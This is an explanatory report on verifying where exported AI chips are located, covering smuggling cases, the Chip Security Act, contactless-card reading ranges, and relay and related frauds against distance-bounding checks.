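# Contactless-card proximity as a model for verifying where AI chips are

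## What a location check on an AI chip has to establish

Location verification means checking a claim about where a device is without relying on its owner's word. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-centre processor, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train or run AI models. Only a handful of firms design and make the best of these chips, which makes it easier for governments to control who gets them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China and other countries of concern, to keep powerful AI away from those who might misuse it. Officials enforcing these controls want to know where the chips end up. Parties to any future international agreement limiting AI computing would need to know the same about each other's chips.

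### Losing sight of a chip after the sale

An export licence covers a shipment, but much can happen to the goods after they arrive. In an interview for Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave two reasons why smuggling is easy. American companies design most of the chips, but factories abroad make them, so American police and customs officers have few chances to intervene. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that will run it.

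The resellers are the hardest part of this chain to watch. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a few large distributors that supply many small resellers scattered around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller plans to divert the chips, though they must ask questions if they see warning signs. American law also applies to the foreign resellers, but enforcing it may require access to company records in another country. The agency in charge is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has a small budget and outdated technology. Its export filings add up what companies have shipped but don't show what is in a building today.

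Estimates of the leakage are large and rough. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with roughly the computing power of one or two leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security have built statistical models on those cases, but the results depend on what share of smuggling goes undetected. Feldgoise used 50% and 90% as illustrations. The true total would be twice the detected amount at 50% and ten times at 90%, a fivefold difference from the same detected cases. The trade clearly exists, however. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into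 China, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

Sending an inspector helps less than one might hope, because an inspector in the right building can still be shown fake servers. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection.

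### Proving which chip is answering

Cryptography offers a better identity check than a sticker. Suppose a data-centre operator in Malaysia tells a US official that a particular H100 is still in its racks. The official's server, which checks the claim, is called the verifier, and the chip, which must support it, is called the prover. The chip holds a secret number, its identity key, which no other chip shares. The manufacturer has published a matching number that anyone can use to check a signature made with the key, but not to forge one.

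In a challenge-response exchange, the server sends the chip a new random value. The chip signs the value with its identity key and returns the signature, which the server checks against the published number. A recording of an earlier reply will fail because the random value changes every time. A replica with a convincing label can't produce a valid signature because it doesn't have the key.

Along with the random value, the chip can sign a statement about itself, such as its model and the version of its internal software. The result is an attestation, a signed statement by a device about what it is and what state it is in. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats a location check as a special kind of attestation.

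An H100 that signs a verifier's challenge could give the same reply from Shenzhen as from anywhere else, because a valid signature shows which key produced the reply but not where the chip is. A contactless bank card also answers a challenge with a secret key, but only for a reader a few centimetres away, so a reader in a known place seems to show where the card is. This suggests a model for AI chips in which the verifier infers a chip's location from the location of the device that challenged it.

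### Four claims about where a chip is

A check could support any of several claims, and they differ in how much they demand of it:

1. The chip is not in a forbidden country.
2. The chip is in a named country.
3. The chip is in a named building.
4. The chip is computing in that building now.

Any measurement of position yields a region in which the chip must lie, and that region has to be small enough to settle the claim. If a chip is in Singapore, showing that it is not in China only requires a region that excludes China, and the Chinese mainland is well over a thousand kilometres away. Showing that the chip is in Singapore requires a region that also excludes Malaysia, which is just across a narrow strait. A method with an error of 200 km could therefore show that the chip is not in China, but not that it is in Singapore.

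Ruling out a country can also be hard if the chip is near its border. IAPS gives the examples of Seoul, about 600 km from Qingdao in China, and Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. A check with the same 200 km error would distinguish Seoul from Qingdao but not Gdańsk from Kaliningrad.

To identify the building a chip is in, a location check must narrow its position to a region tens of metres across or smaller, since data centres often stand next to one another. Even for the less demanding task of finding large clusters of chips that might be training a model, IAPS considers anything coarser than several kilometres impractical. Checking a claim that a chip is in a particular country or building also requires a record of which chip it is, who bought it and where it should be. Avellar and Grunewald make the same point about inspectors, who can confirm that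 the right chips are present only if someone has told them which chips to expect.

Better maps do not show whether a chip is computing at a site now. Showing that requires precision in time as well as in space, and evidence from a working chip. An inspector who reads serial numbers learns only where the chips were on the day of the visit. A chip in a crate cannot answer a challenge, which is why Avellar and Grunewald warn that timed electronic checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Even a prompt reply shows only that the chip has power and can sign, which it could do while otherwise idle.

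All four claims could be true of a chip that is being used in a way the export controls are meant to prevent. A Chinese company can rent processors in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without the chips ever leaving the building. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat who is using the chips, and for what, as separate things to verify. Congress is considering separate language on remote access.

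Weaker evidence that doesn't show where a chip is can still help regulators decide which owner to question first. IAPS proposes that they watch for chips that stop reporting, chips that report from implausible places such as the middle of an ocean, and chips whose response times suddenly change, which could mean someone has moved them.

### Who might try to defeat the check

How secure the check has to be depends on who owns the chip. IAPS follows Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) in classifying adversaries by how much they will spend and how much they mind getting caught.

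A minimally adversarial owner spends little on cheating and strongly wants to avoid discovery. IAPS gives the example of an American technology company, for which basic security will probably be enough because the threat of punishment is the main deterrent. A covertly adversarial owner will spend substantial sums but still wants to stay hidden. Examples include international shell companies and firms with suspicious ties to rival governments, and checks on them need exceptionally secure software or hardware. An openly adversarial owner, such as a rogue state or its intelligence agency, has large resources and does not care who finds out. IAPS calls for provably secure software or hardware in this case, which includes the harder kinds of treaty verification.

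A location check has to be hard to fake, however precise it is. GPS can place a receiver to within about 3 m in good conditions, but its civilian signals are unencrypted, and IAPS considers them easy to fake. A receiver that picks up fake signals will report a precise but wrong position. GPS might be enough for a company that would never risk the fraud, though satellite signals often do not reach the inside of a data centre.

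An adversary can also block the check so that no reply arrives. The missing reply invites an investigation, which harms a covert adversary much more than an open one. The alleged Super Micro scheme looks covert in this sense, because building replica servers makes sense only for someone who needs to satisfy an inspector.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification a condition of exporting advanced chips. Republican Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 May 2025, with Democrat Bill Foster as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate companion bill. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text 42–0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

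That text, which Rehman quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), tells the Secretary of Commerce to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism must enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. It may be software, firmware, hardware or something physical. "Periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved destination would count, as would ping-based checks, which time messages between the chip and trusted servers. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds company attestations, which are a firm's own statements about its chips and are very different from an attestation that a chip signs with its identity key. Only one mechanism is needed, and the Commerce Department decides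 which one.

The bill requires only the easiest of the four claims above, that the chip is not in a forbidden country. An audit at the approved destination would support a stronger claim, about the building, at least for the day of the visit. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the bill, wants tags on exported chips "so we can tell what country it goes to", which is more than the committee's text requires.

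The committee also gave the department more time than the original bill had done:

| Step | Version of May 2025 | Version of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Set up reporting of failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Finish an assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
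| Require stronger mechanisms judged appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

These are maximum times, and the department could move faster. If it used all the time available, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment, or might never become compulsory. The reporting rule would cover every case in which a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time for repairs. A chip that stopped responding would therefore eventually have to be reported.

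Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, has a good objection to the word "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unscheduled visits. The text would allow unannounced audits but does not require them. It also allows, but does not require, the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Without that record, a claim that a chip is in a named place is hard to test.

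The wording kept changing after the committee vote. The March text requires verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible on the day the bill becomes law. A revised Huizenga amendment of 28 June, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), kept the one-year deadline but replaced the practicability qualification with one beginning "to the extent consistent with".

By late August the bill was part of the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, together with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. Chalfant (2026), in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, reported that three conservative groups were pressing House leaders to pass all three. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, approved the bill on 3 December. It was not yet law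 as of 4 December, but Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the final defence bill, which they might release within days. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than half a century, so the bill's chances of becoming law look good.

### The dispute over feasibility

Supporters think the bill could catch smuggling that existing enforcement misses. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, endorses it as a way to keep advanced chips from unauthorised countries and users in what it regards as an arms race with the Chinese Communist Party. Feldgoise makes a more limited case for location checks in general. He argues that they would give investigators leads and deter some smugglers by forcing them to spend money on evasion, though he says nobody can know how many would be deterred. IAPS made a commercial argument too. It estimated that a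 software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years, and suggested that tracking chips could reduce the need for export bans on whole countries.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says that in private technical discussions Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked it to confirm this. Foster's recollection fits with Nvidia's announcement on 30 November that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run Nvidia's tracking software.

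The association's word "new" is fair for ping-based checks. Avellar and Grunewald also class these as novel in export control, but they rate the checks' likely effectiveness as high and judge that about a year is enough to introduce them. "New" does not fit on-site inspection, an established method that the bill would also accept. The association's other word, "infeasible", is hard to sustain because the bill offers a choice of mechanisms and requires only what is practicable.

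The objection that location checks are untested has more force, because a system that works for cooperative owners may fail against a covert adversary. CSET's researchers assessed five kinds of method for whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria, and Feldgoise said that ping-based checks still have serious limitations. Inventory-management tools did not meet the security criterion, but the Commerce Department might accept inventory monitoring under the bill. A company could then comply with the law while offering little evidence against a determined smuggler.

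## Why a short reading range makes the reader's position informative

When an employee holds a contactless card to the reader on the wall by an office door, the reader powers the card and queries it, and the door unlocks if the card responds correctly. Because the reader is fixed in place and the card can respond only from a short distance, the employer can infer that the card was at that door, even though neither device measured a position. *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (Hancke and Kuhn, 2005) notes that organisations often use contactless cards to link a person with a place in this way. These cards are a type of RFID (radio-frequency identification) technology.

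### How a card with no battery answers

An ordinary contactless card is passive, meaning that it has no battery. It contains a chip and a coil of wire, and the chip runs entirely on energy from the reader. The standards for these cards come from two bodies that publish jointly, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). The exchange in ISO/IEC's *Cards and security devices for personal identification* (2020) goes as follows:

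1. The reader sends an alternating current through its own coil. The current produces a magnetic field that oscillates 13.56 million times a second (13.56 MHz).
2. When the card enters the field, the changing magnetism induces a voltage in the card's coil. This is inductive coupling, the effect on which transformers depend. The voltage starts up the chip, which waits silently for a command.
3. The reader sends a command by weakening or interrupting the field in a pattern of short pulses.
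4. The chip works out its answer and sends it by switching an electrical load on and off, so that the card draws more power at some moments and less at others. Each switch slightly changes the voltage across the reader's coil, and the reader decodes the pattern.

A passive card has no transmitter, so it can respond only by disturbing the field that the reader produces, which engineers call load modulation. If that field is too weak to run the chip, the card cannot respond.

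The field also stays close to the coil. A radio wave at 13.56 MHz is about 22 m long, and within roughly 3.5 m of a small coil most of the field's energy is stored around the coil instead of travelling away. Jankowski-Mihułowicz's *Field Conditions of Interrogation Zone in Anticollision Radio Frequency Identification Systems* treats this stored energy as the working principle of all inductively coupled systems.

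### How quickly the field weakens

For a circular coil with one turn, the field strength H on the line through its centre is

H = I R² / [2 (R² + d²)^(3/2)]

where I is the current, R is the coil's radius and d is the distance from its centre. A more exact formula comes from Greene (1967), in *The Near-Zone Magnetic Field of a Small Circular-Loop Antenna*, who needed it to calibrate measuring instruments at the US National Bureau of Standards. It allows for the size of the receiving coil and the time the field takes to spread. With a very small receiving coil and a low frequency, it reduces to the formula above. At 13.56 MHz the frequency correction is only about 1% at a distance of 50 cm, so the simple version is good enough here.

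Take a coil with a radius of 5 cm, and compare a card 10 cm away with one 50 cm away. The current and the R² on top are the same in both cases, so only the term in brackets matters:

- At 10 cm, (25 + 100)^(3/2) is about 1,398.
- At 50 cm, (25 + 2,500)^(3/2) is about 126,880.

The field at 50 cm is therefore about 91 times weaker, and the voltage in the card's coil falls in the same proportion. Power is proportional to the square of voltage, so the card has roughly 8,000 times less power. The card's reply is also weaker, because the reader's field weakens on the way out and the card's disturbance of it weakens again on the way back.

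At distances much larger than the reader's coil, the magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves an eighth of the field. A radio wave far from its source loses only half its field strength when the distance doubles.

The field's reach also depends on the coil's size. A small loop makes a strong field that drops rapidly beyond about one diameter, while a large loop makes a weaker field that extends further, as Microwave Journal's *Segmented magnetic antennas for near field UHF RFID* explains. By the formula, a 25 cm coil carrying the same current as the 5 cm coil has a field five times weaker at its centre but about 18 times stronger at 50 cm.

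### Proximity cards and vicinity cards

Two families of standards use 13.56 MHz. ISO/IEC 14443 covers proximity cards, which people hold against a reader to pay or to pass a passport gate. ISO/IEC 15693 covers vicinity cards, which work from farther away. According to Campus ID News, ISO/IEC 15693 was created because industry wanted a range greater than 10 cm. ISO/IEC's *Identification cards* (2006) describes people carrying vicinity cards in a purse or wallet, or attaching them to bags and valuables so that a nearby reader can keep track of them.

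| | Proximity cards (ISO/IEC 14443) | Vicinity cards (ISO/IEC 15693) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical uses | Payment, passports, access badges | Access control, inventory, tracking of objects |
| Weakest field in which the card must work | 1.5 A/m (full-size card) | 0.15 A/m |
| Strongest field in which the card must work | 7.5 A/m (full-size card) | 5 A/m |
| Data rate from reader to card | 106 kbit/s to about 27 Mbit/s | 1.65 or about 26 kbit/s |
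| Nominal range | About 10 cm | About 50 cm to 1 m or more |

Field strength is in amperes per metre (A/m). The vicinity figures come from ISO/IEC's *Cards and security devices for personal identification* (2019). A vicinity card must operate at a tenth of the field strength that a full-size proximity card needs.

Vicinity cards achieve their longer range partly by receiving data slowly. Whenever the reader interrupts its field to send data, it also interrupts the card's power supply. In one common proximity mode, each bit lasts 9.4 microseconds, and the reader almost switches off the field for two or three microseconds during most bits. The slowest vicinity mode, which goes back to ISO/IEC's *Identification cards* (2000), takes 4.8 milliseconds to send a byte and needs only one pause of about 9.4 microseconds, whose timing encodes the byte's value. The field is on for about 99.8% of the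 time, so the card can draw energy almost continuously.

Reducing the power a card needs is not enough to extend its range from 10 cm to a metre. Suppose the 5 cm coil produces 7.5 A/m at its centre, the most that a full-size proximity card has to tolerate. By the formula, the field drops to 1.5 A/m at about 7 cm, where a proximity card may stop working, and to 0.15 A/m at about 18 cm. A card that needs ten times less field therefore gains only about 11 cm. Enlarging the coil makes much more difference. A coil with a radius of 25 cm and a field of 5 A/m at its centre would still produce 0.15 A/m at about 76 cm. These figures ignore the card's effect on the field, but they show why a long-range reader looks more like a gate than a payment terminal.

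### Why the published ranges disagree

Published reading ranges for proximity cards are fairly close together. Security Magazine's *When is retrofit a matter of inches* gives a range of up to four inches (10 cm), and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2007 *Guidelines for Securing RFID Systems* gives a typical range of 7 to 15 cm.

Figures for vicinity cards vary more. Some sources give about 50 cm. RFID Journal's *What Are the Differences Between Close Coupling, Proximity and Vicinity Cards?* gives 0.9 m, which agrees with the 36 inches in Security Magazine. The ISO/IEC description of 2006 allows up to 1 m. For long-range inductive systems in general, Jankowski-Mihułowicz gives a range of a few dozen centimetres to several metres.

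These figures can all be right, because neither standard fixes a distance. Both specify the field in which a card must work and leave the manufacturer to declare where the reader provides that field. The manufacturer may state this as a range, such as "0 to X cm", where X depends on the size of the reader's coil and the current through it.

Both law and engineering limit the current. The 1 m in the 2006 description is the range of a reader that obeys international radio regulations. Jankowski-Mihułowicz reports that European rules limit the magnetic field of these systems to about 0.001 A/m at 10 m. Even a vicinity card needs 150 times as much, so a reader that obeys the limit could not power one from 10 m away.

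Test conditions also affect the measured range. ISO/IEC's *Identification cards* (2012), an amendment to the proximity standard, gives the example of a range measured with the two coils parallel and centred on each other, which is close to the best case. A card held edge-on to the reader catches much less of the field. Writing to a card's memory takes a field several per cent stronger than reading from it, so the range for writing is slightly shorter. Several cards in the same field can disturb one another, and those near its edge may stop responding. Jankowski-Mihułowicz stresses that performance changes gradually around the limits of the range.

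### From the reader's place to the card's

The employer's reasoning at the office door has four premises:

1. The verifier knows where the reader is.
2. The reader can exchange messages only with a device close to it.
3. The answer comes from the genuine card.
4. Whatever produced the answer was within the reader's range.

If all four premises are true, the reader's position gives the card's position to within the reading range. The third premise depends on the card's secret key, since anyone could build a device that merely responds. The fourth is distinct from the second because a device beside the reader could pass the challenge to a genuine card far away, in which case the second would be true and the fourth false.

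The first two premises also determine how precise the conclusion can be. If the verifier knows the reader's position to within e metres, and the link reaches no further than r metres, the card must be within e + r metres of where the verifier believes the reader is. For a proximity reader on a known wall, e is almost zero and r is perhaps 0.15 m, so the verifier can locate the card far more precisely than with GPS. If the verifier knows only that a handheld reader is in a building 200 m long, the card could be anywhere in or right beside that building, and the short range adds almost nothing. If the verifier knows only that the reader is in Singapore, it learns only that the card is in Singapore too.

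A correct answer is evidence that the card is near, but getting no answer is only weak evidence that it is far away. The card may be at a bad angle, or someone may have shielded or broken it.

### Whether the reader is where it should be

The first premise is easy to satisfy at the office door, because the employer bought the reader, had it fixed to the wall and connected it to the company's computers. NIST notes that most wired readers are in fixed locations, where the tagged objects come to them. Wireless handheld readers let staff walk around and collect data from objects that stay put. When a handheld reader gets an answer, the card was beside it, but the short range doesn't help establish where they both were. A wired reader can also be moved, and if its owner reconnects it in another building, its reports can look the same as before.

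A dishonest reader is a more serious problem than a mobile one. It could report that a card answered when no card was present, or report a real answer with a false position.

A challenge-response exchange can catch invented answers if a distant official's server chooses the challenge and checks the signature itself, and the reader only carries messages. False claims about the reader's position are harder to catch, because a signature made in Kuala Lumpur is still valid if the reader's owner claims the reader is in Penang.

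Hancke and Kuhn explicitly state this kind of limit for their own, more demanding protocol, which also measures how long a card takes to reply. In their scheme, the reader is the verifier. The exchange can convince the reader that a card is near, but it proves nothing to a third party who does not trust the reader.

At the office door this does little harm, because the employer owns the reader and the person under suspicion holds only the card. With AI chips, control could easily be reversed. A government official, perhaps on another continent, wants the evidence, but the reader would have to sit in a data centre run by the company whose claim is in doubt. If the company also controls the reader, the official has to take the company's word for where the reader is, which the location check was supposed to make unnecessary.

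The official would then have to locate the reader instead of the chip. This could still be progress if the reader is easier to keep in place or inspect than the chip, but the short range doesn't help locate the reader.

### How far the link can stretch

The second premise is that the reader can exchange messages only with something close to it. Nominal range only weakly supports this, because it describes ordinary equipment designed to work reliably and legally. Someone trying to deceive a verifier could use equipment that is unreliable or illegal. NIST cites researchers who read a proximity card from at least 25 cm, well beyond the typical 7 to 15 cm.

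It also cites researchers who overheard exchanges between proximity cards and readers from up to 15 m away. This is a hundred times the top of the normal range, but that range is for reading a card, which is harder than eavesdropping. To get a new answer from a passive card, a device has to deliver enough energy to run the chip and then detect the card's faint reply. An eavesdropper has its own power supply and only has to detect signals from an exchange that a legitimate reader is already powering. The reader's signals can usually be detected from further away than the card's, because a passive card replies with only a fraction of the reader's power. Detecting that an exchange is taking place, without decoding it, is possible from even further away.

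Overhearing threatens privacy, and a passport holder has good reason to care whether a stranger 15 m away can pick up the exchange between passport and reader. But overhearing weakens the second premise much less, because a recorded answer will not satisfy a new challenge. The relevant distance for a location check is how far away a reader can power a card, challenge it and receive its reply.

Physics makes the reading range progressively harder to extend but sets no fixed maximum. At distances well beyond the coil's own size, doubling the range at which a given coil can power a card takes eight times the current and increases the power lost as heat in the coil 64 times. A larger coil helps, as vicinity readers show, but eventually becomes unwieldy. The card's reply also grows fainter with distance. A determined adversary might extend a 10 cm range severalfold, but could not extend it to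 the distance between two cities.

A reading range several times longer than expected matters a great deal for a payment, since a customer whose card is read at 10 cm probably meant to pay, while a card read at a metre might belong to the next person in the queue. But a true range of 25 cm, or even several metres, is still precise enough to show that a chip is in a particular building. The second premise is therefore much safer to rely on for export control than for banking.

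This safety depends on the card being passive. NIST notes that tags with batteries can communicate over greater distances and respond to weaker signals, because they don't need the reader's energy. The 2020 edition of the proximity standard already allows a device to answer by generating its own magnetic field instead of only loading the reader's. The device must still detect the reader's commands and send a reply the reader can detect, and magnetic fields at 13.56 MHz weaken quickly with distance, so the range remains short. But the verifier can no longer argue that a distant device would have had no power to answer. That argument would also not apply to an AI chip itself, because the chip draws power from its server.

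## How a relay separates the answer from the place

The employer's reasoning at the office door rested on four premises. A relay makes only the last one false, that whatever produced the answer was within the reader's range. A device beside the reader picks up the challenge and forwards it to a genuine card, which could be in another city. The card answers as it would answer any reader, and its reply travels back the same way. The reader is still where the verifier thinks it is, it is still exchanging messages with a device a few centimetres away, and the answer still comes from the right key.

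Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, in *A Framework for Analyzing RFID Distance Bounding Protocols*, define a relay as an attack in which the adversary only passes on messages unchanged. It is the simplest kind of man-in-the-middle attack. In other kinds, the adversary may also withhold messages or insert new ones. Because a relay doesn't alter the messages, the adversary doesn't need to know what protocol the card and the reader are using.

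### Why stronger encryption does not help

Cryptography can stop someone from forging an answer without the key, replaying an old answer or altering a message on its way, but a relay does none of these things. It passes the reader's challenge to the genuine card and returns the card's answer. A longer key makes forgery harder, but the genuine card has that key and answers correctly. Encrypting the whole conversation doesn't stop the relay, because it can forward messages without reading them. A fresh random challenge defeats a recording, but the relay delivers the new challenge to the card, which answers it.

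Requiring the reader to prove its identity too, so that the card answers only legitimate readers, adds no protection against a relay. The reader at the far end is legitimate, so the relay can carry its proof to the card just as it carries the card's proof to the reader. Bengio, Brassard and colleagues (1991) explain this in *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems*, where they note that many people had proposed the measure.

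A relay has to work live because each challenge is new. A smuggler who relied on one would therefore have to keep the real AI chip powered and reachable whenever the verifier might send a challenge. This is inconvenient, but a chip doing useful work already has power and usually a network connection.

Bengio and colleagues proposed cutting the link. The holder hands over the card, and the checker puts it in a box that becomes a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, when the door closes. The exchange then takes place inside the box. They admit that another channel, such as ultrasound, might still get through. This could work at a border post, but not for a distant official questioning a chip in a data centre, because the chip has to communicate with the outside world to answer. The other remedy is to time the reply, since a signal takes longer to travel a longer path.

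### From a chess trick to the mafia fraud

The idea is older than contactless cards. In 1976, the mathematician John Conway described a little girl who cannot play chess but takes on two grandmasters by post. She copies each one's moves into her letters to the other, so she either wins one game or draws both. Each grandmaster is really playing the other, but might conclude from the moves he receives that the girl is a strong player.

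Cryptographers took up the trick a decade later. Adi Shamir and his colleagues had designed identification schemes based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove they know a secret without revealing anything about it. Shamir told the *New York Times* that he could visit a "Mafia-owned store a million successive times" and the owners still could not impersonate him.

Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio presented a counterexample at the Crypto '87 conference in *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*. A diner pays by card at a mafia-owned restaurant while another member of the gang, claiming to be the diner, buys a diamond from a jeweller. The gang relays the jeweller's questions to the diner's card and the card's answers back to the jeweller, who accepts the false identity. The three named this the mafia fraud, after Shamir's remark. The zero-knowledge guarantee holds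 throughout, because the fraud works without the restaurant owner learning anything about the diner's secret.

The fraud looked far-fetched at first because an honest person had to take part at the right moment without noticing. Avoine and colleagues point out that contactless cards removed this difficulty. The cards answer any reader in range without their holder's agreement or knowledge, so a bank card in a swimming-pool locker could pay for someone else's shopping while its owner swims.

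Avoine and colleagues report that Hancke demonstrated a relay over 50 m in 2005. Hlavac and Rosa (2007) studied Czech passports in *A Note on the Relay Attacks on e-passports* and traced their weakness to the lower layers of ISO/IEC 14443, the proximity-card standard. They considered the behaviour of those layers unavoidable and asked whether the passports should have used a different protocol.

How much a relay matters depends on the claim it is meant to support. A 50 m relay is enough to charge a train ticket to somebody else in the queue. To defeat an export control, a relay has to cross a border, and a chip 50 m from where it seems to be is probably still in the same data centre and almost certainly in the same country.

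### How far away the standard lets a card be

The proximity-card standard limits how long a reader waits for a card to start its reply. New Media Development Association's *Proximity Communication Interface Implementation Specifications* (2001), a Japanese guide to the standard, gives the formula:

waiting time = (256 × 16 / f) × 2ⁿ

Here f is the reader's frequency of 13.56 million cycles a second, and n is a whole number that the card sends when the exchange begins. With n = 0, the waiting time is 4,096 divided by 13.56 million, or about 302 microseconds. Each increase of one in n doubles the waiting time, up to a maximum of 4.949 seconds at n = 14.

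No signal travels faster than light, which moves at about 300,000 km a second. If a reader waits t seconds for an answer, the round trip can be at most 300,000 × t km, so the card can be at most half that distance away. With the shortest waiting time, the round trip can be about 90 km, so the card could be about 45 km away.

| Setting | Waiting time | Greatest possible distance to the card |
|---|---|---|
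| Shortest | 302 microseconds | 45 km |
| Default | 4.83 milliseconds | 725 km |
| Longest | 4.949 seconds | 742,000 km |

The longest waiting time would allow a relay over nearly twice the distance to the Moon. Two places on Earth are never more than about 20,000 km apart along the surface, and light could make that round trip in 0.13 seconds. Even the shortest waiting time would allow a relay from Singapore into Malaysia.

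These distances are upper limits, because they assume that the card computes its answer and the relay passes messages on instantly. Signals in optical fibre also travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light. At the shortest setting, these delays could use up most of the 302 microseconds, so the card would have to be much closer. At the longest setting they hardly matter, and Avoine and colleagues conclude that a relay could span thousands of kilometres.

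The standard is so generous because the limit determines when the reader stops waiting for a card that has failed or left the field, and an honest card may need a long time. *Design of a Secure Distance-Bounding Channel for RFID* (Hancke, 2010) gives the example of a smart card that takes 100 milliseconds to compute a public-key signature, about 20 times the default waiting time. A card that needs longer can request up to 59 times the waiting time, but no more than the 4.949-second maximum. Documentation from the reader manufacturer Baltech gives the same maximum for the standard's 2008 edition, and the 2018 ISO/IEC edition still has clauses on the waiting time and its extension.

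So the card being tested largely sets its own deadline for replying. This is sensible for completing payments, but it makes the deadline almost useless as evidence of where the card is. A card reader could enforce a much shorter deadline, but it would then reject slow cards even when no relay is involved.

### Who is cheating

Not every false claim about distance comes from a relay run by strangers. Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues, in *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols*, sort the possibilities by asking whether the prover is honest, whether it acts alone and, if not, whether any of the others involved are honest. Their answers give four kinds of fraud:

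| Fraud | Is the prover honest? | Who else takes part? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia fraud | Yes | A dishonest outsider | A gang buys a diamond in a diner's name |
| Distance fraud | No | Nobody | An offender under home confinement goes out while his ankle bracelet seems to be at home |
| Terrorist fraud | No | A dishonest accomplice | A traveller crosses a border using answers that a willing friend sends from elsewhere |
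| Distance hijacking | No | Honest provers near the verifier | A thief outside a secure building passes for someone inside by exploiting an employee's card |

Avoine and colleagues object to the way people often use "mafia fraud" and "relay" as synonyms. Mafia fraud also includes attacks in which an outsider alters messages or adds new ones, whereas a pure relay only copies them.

In distance fraud, a prover acting alone tries to seem closer than it is. For example, it might send its answer before the challenge arrives, if the protocol allows that.

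Terrorist fraud takes its name from the border example, which Bengio and colleagues thought could be disastrous if the traveller were a terrorist. The holder of the key helps the accomplice through one check but keeps the key. Cremers and colleagues suggest that the holder keeps it because the accomplice could later use it to impersonate its owner, or because it could serve as evidence of the fraud. If the holder did hand over the key, the verifier could not tell the two people apart, because such a system is "identifying the key rather than the individual", a phrase Bengio and colleagues quote from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons.

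Distance hijacking needs no accomplice. In an example from Cremers and colleagues, a thief with a stolen smartcard sits in a van outside a secure building whose computer accepts logins only from people inside. An employee's card completes the part of the exchange that measures distance normally, and the thief gets the computer to credit the result to the stolen card without the employee's knowledge. Cremers and colleagues examined 19 published protocols designed to measure distance securely and found hijacking attacks on ten, including some that resisted the three older frauds.

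Cremers and colleagues assume the verifier is honest in all four categories, reasoning that a dishonest verifier would only be attacking itself. That reasoning does not hold when the verifier is a reader that belongs to the company under suspicion.

### When the holder is the suspect

When thieves relay a bank card, the cardholder loses money, so she wants the bank to detect the fraud. She will keep the card safe, report strange payments and tell the bank truthfully where she was. The bank can design defences that rely on her cooperation, for instance by asking her to approve a payment on her phone.

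The holder of a smuggled AI chip gains from the deception. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) describe an adversary who moves the real chip and leaves a decoy to answer challenges. The replica servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme had a similar purpose, but they only had to pass a visual inspection. A decoy that forwarded each challenge to the real chip would also pass a cryptographic check, whether the challenge came from a reader in the room or over the internet. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for location estimates that are "robust against adversarial tampering".

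The type of fraud depends on whether "the prover" means the chip or its owner. If the owner relays the answers of a chip whose key and software are intact, the chip is an honest prover and the owner is committing mafia fraud. Hancke makes a similar point about smart cards. A user who can't reach the key inside a card could still send it questions and pass on its replies, which comes close to a relay, though some designers assume that protecting the key makes distance fraud unlikely.

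If the owner can also change how the chip behaves or extract its key, the chip becomes a dishonest prover, and the other frauds matter too. Sealing the key inside the chip makes those frauds harder but does not stop a relay.

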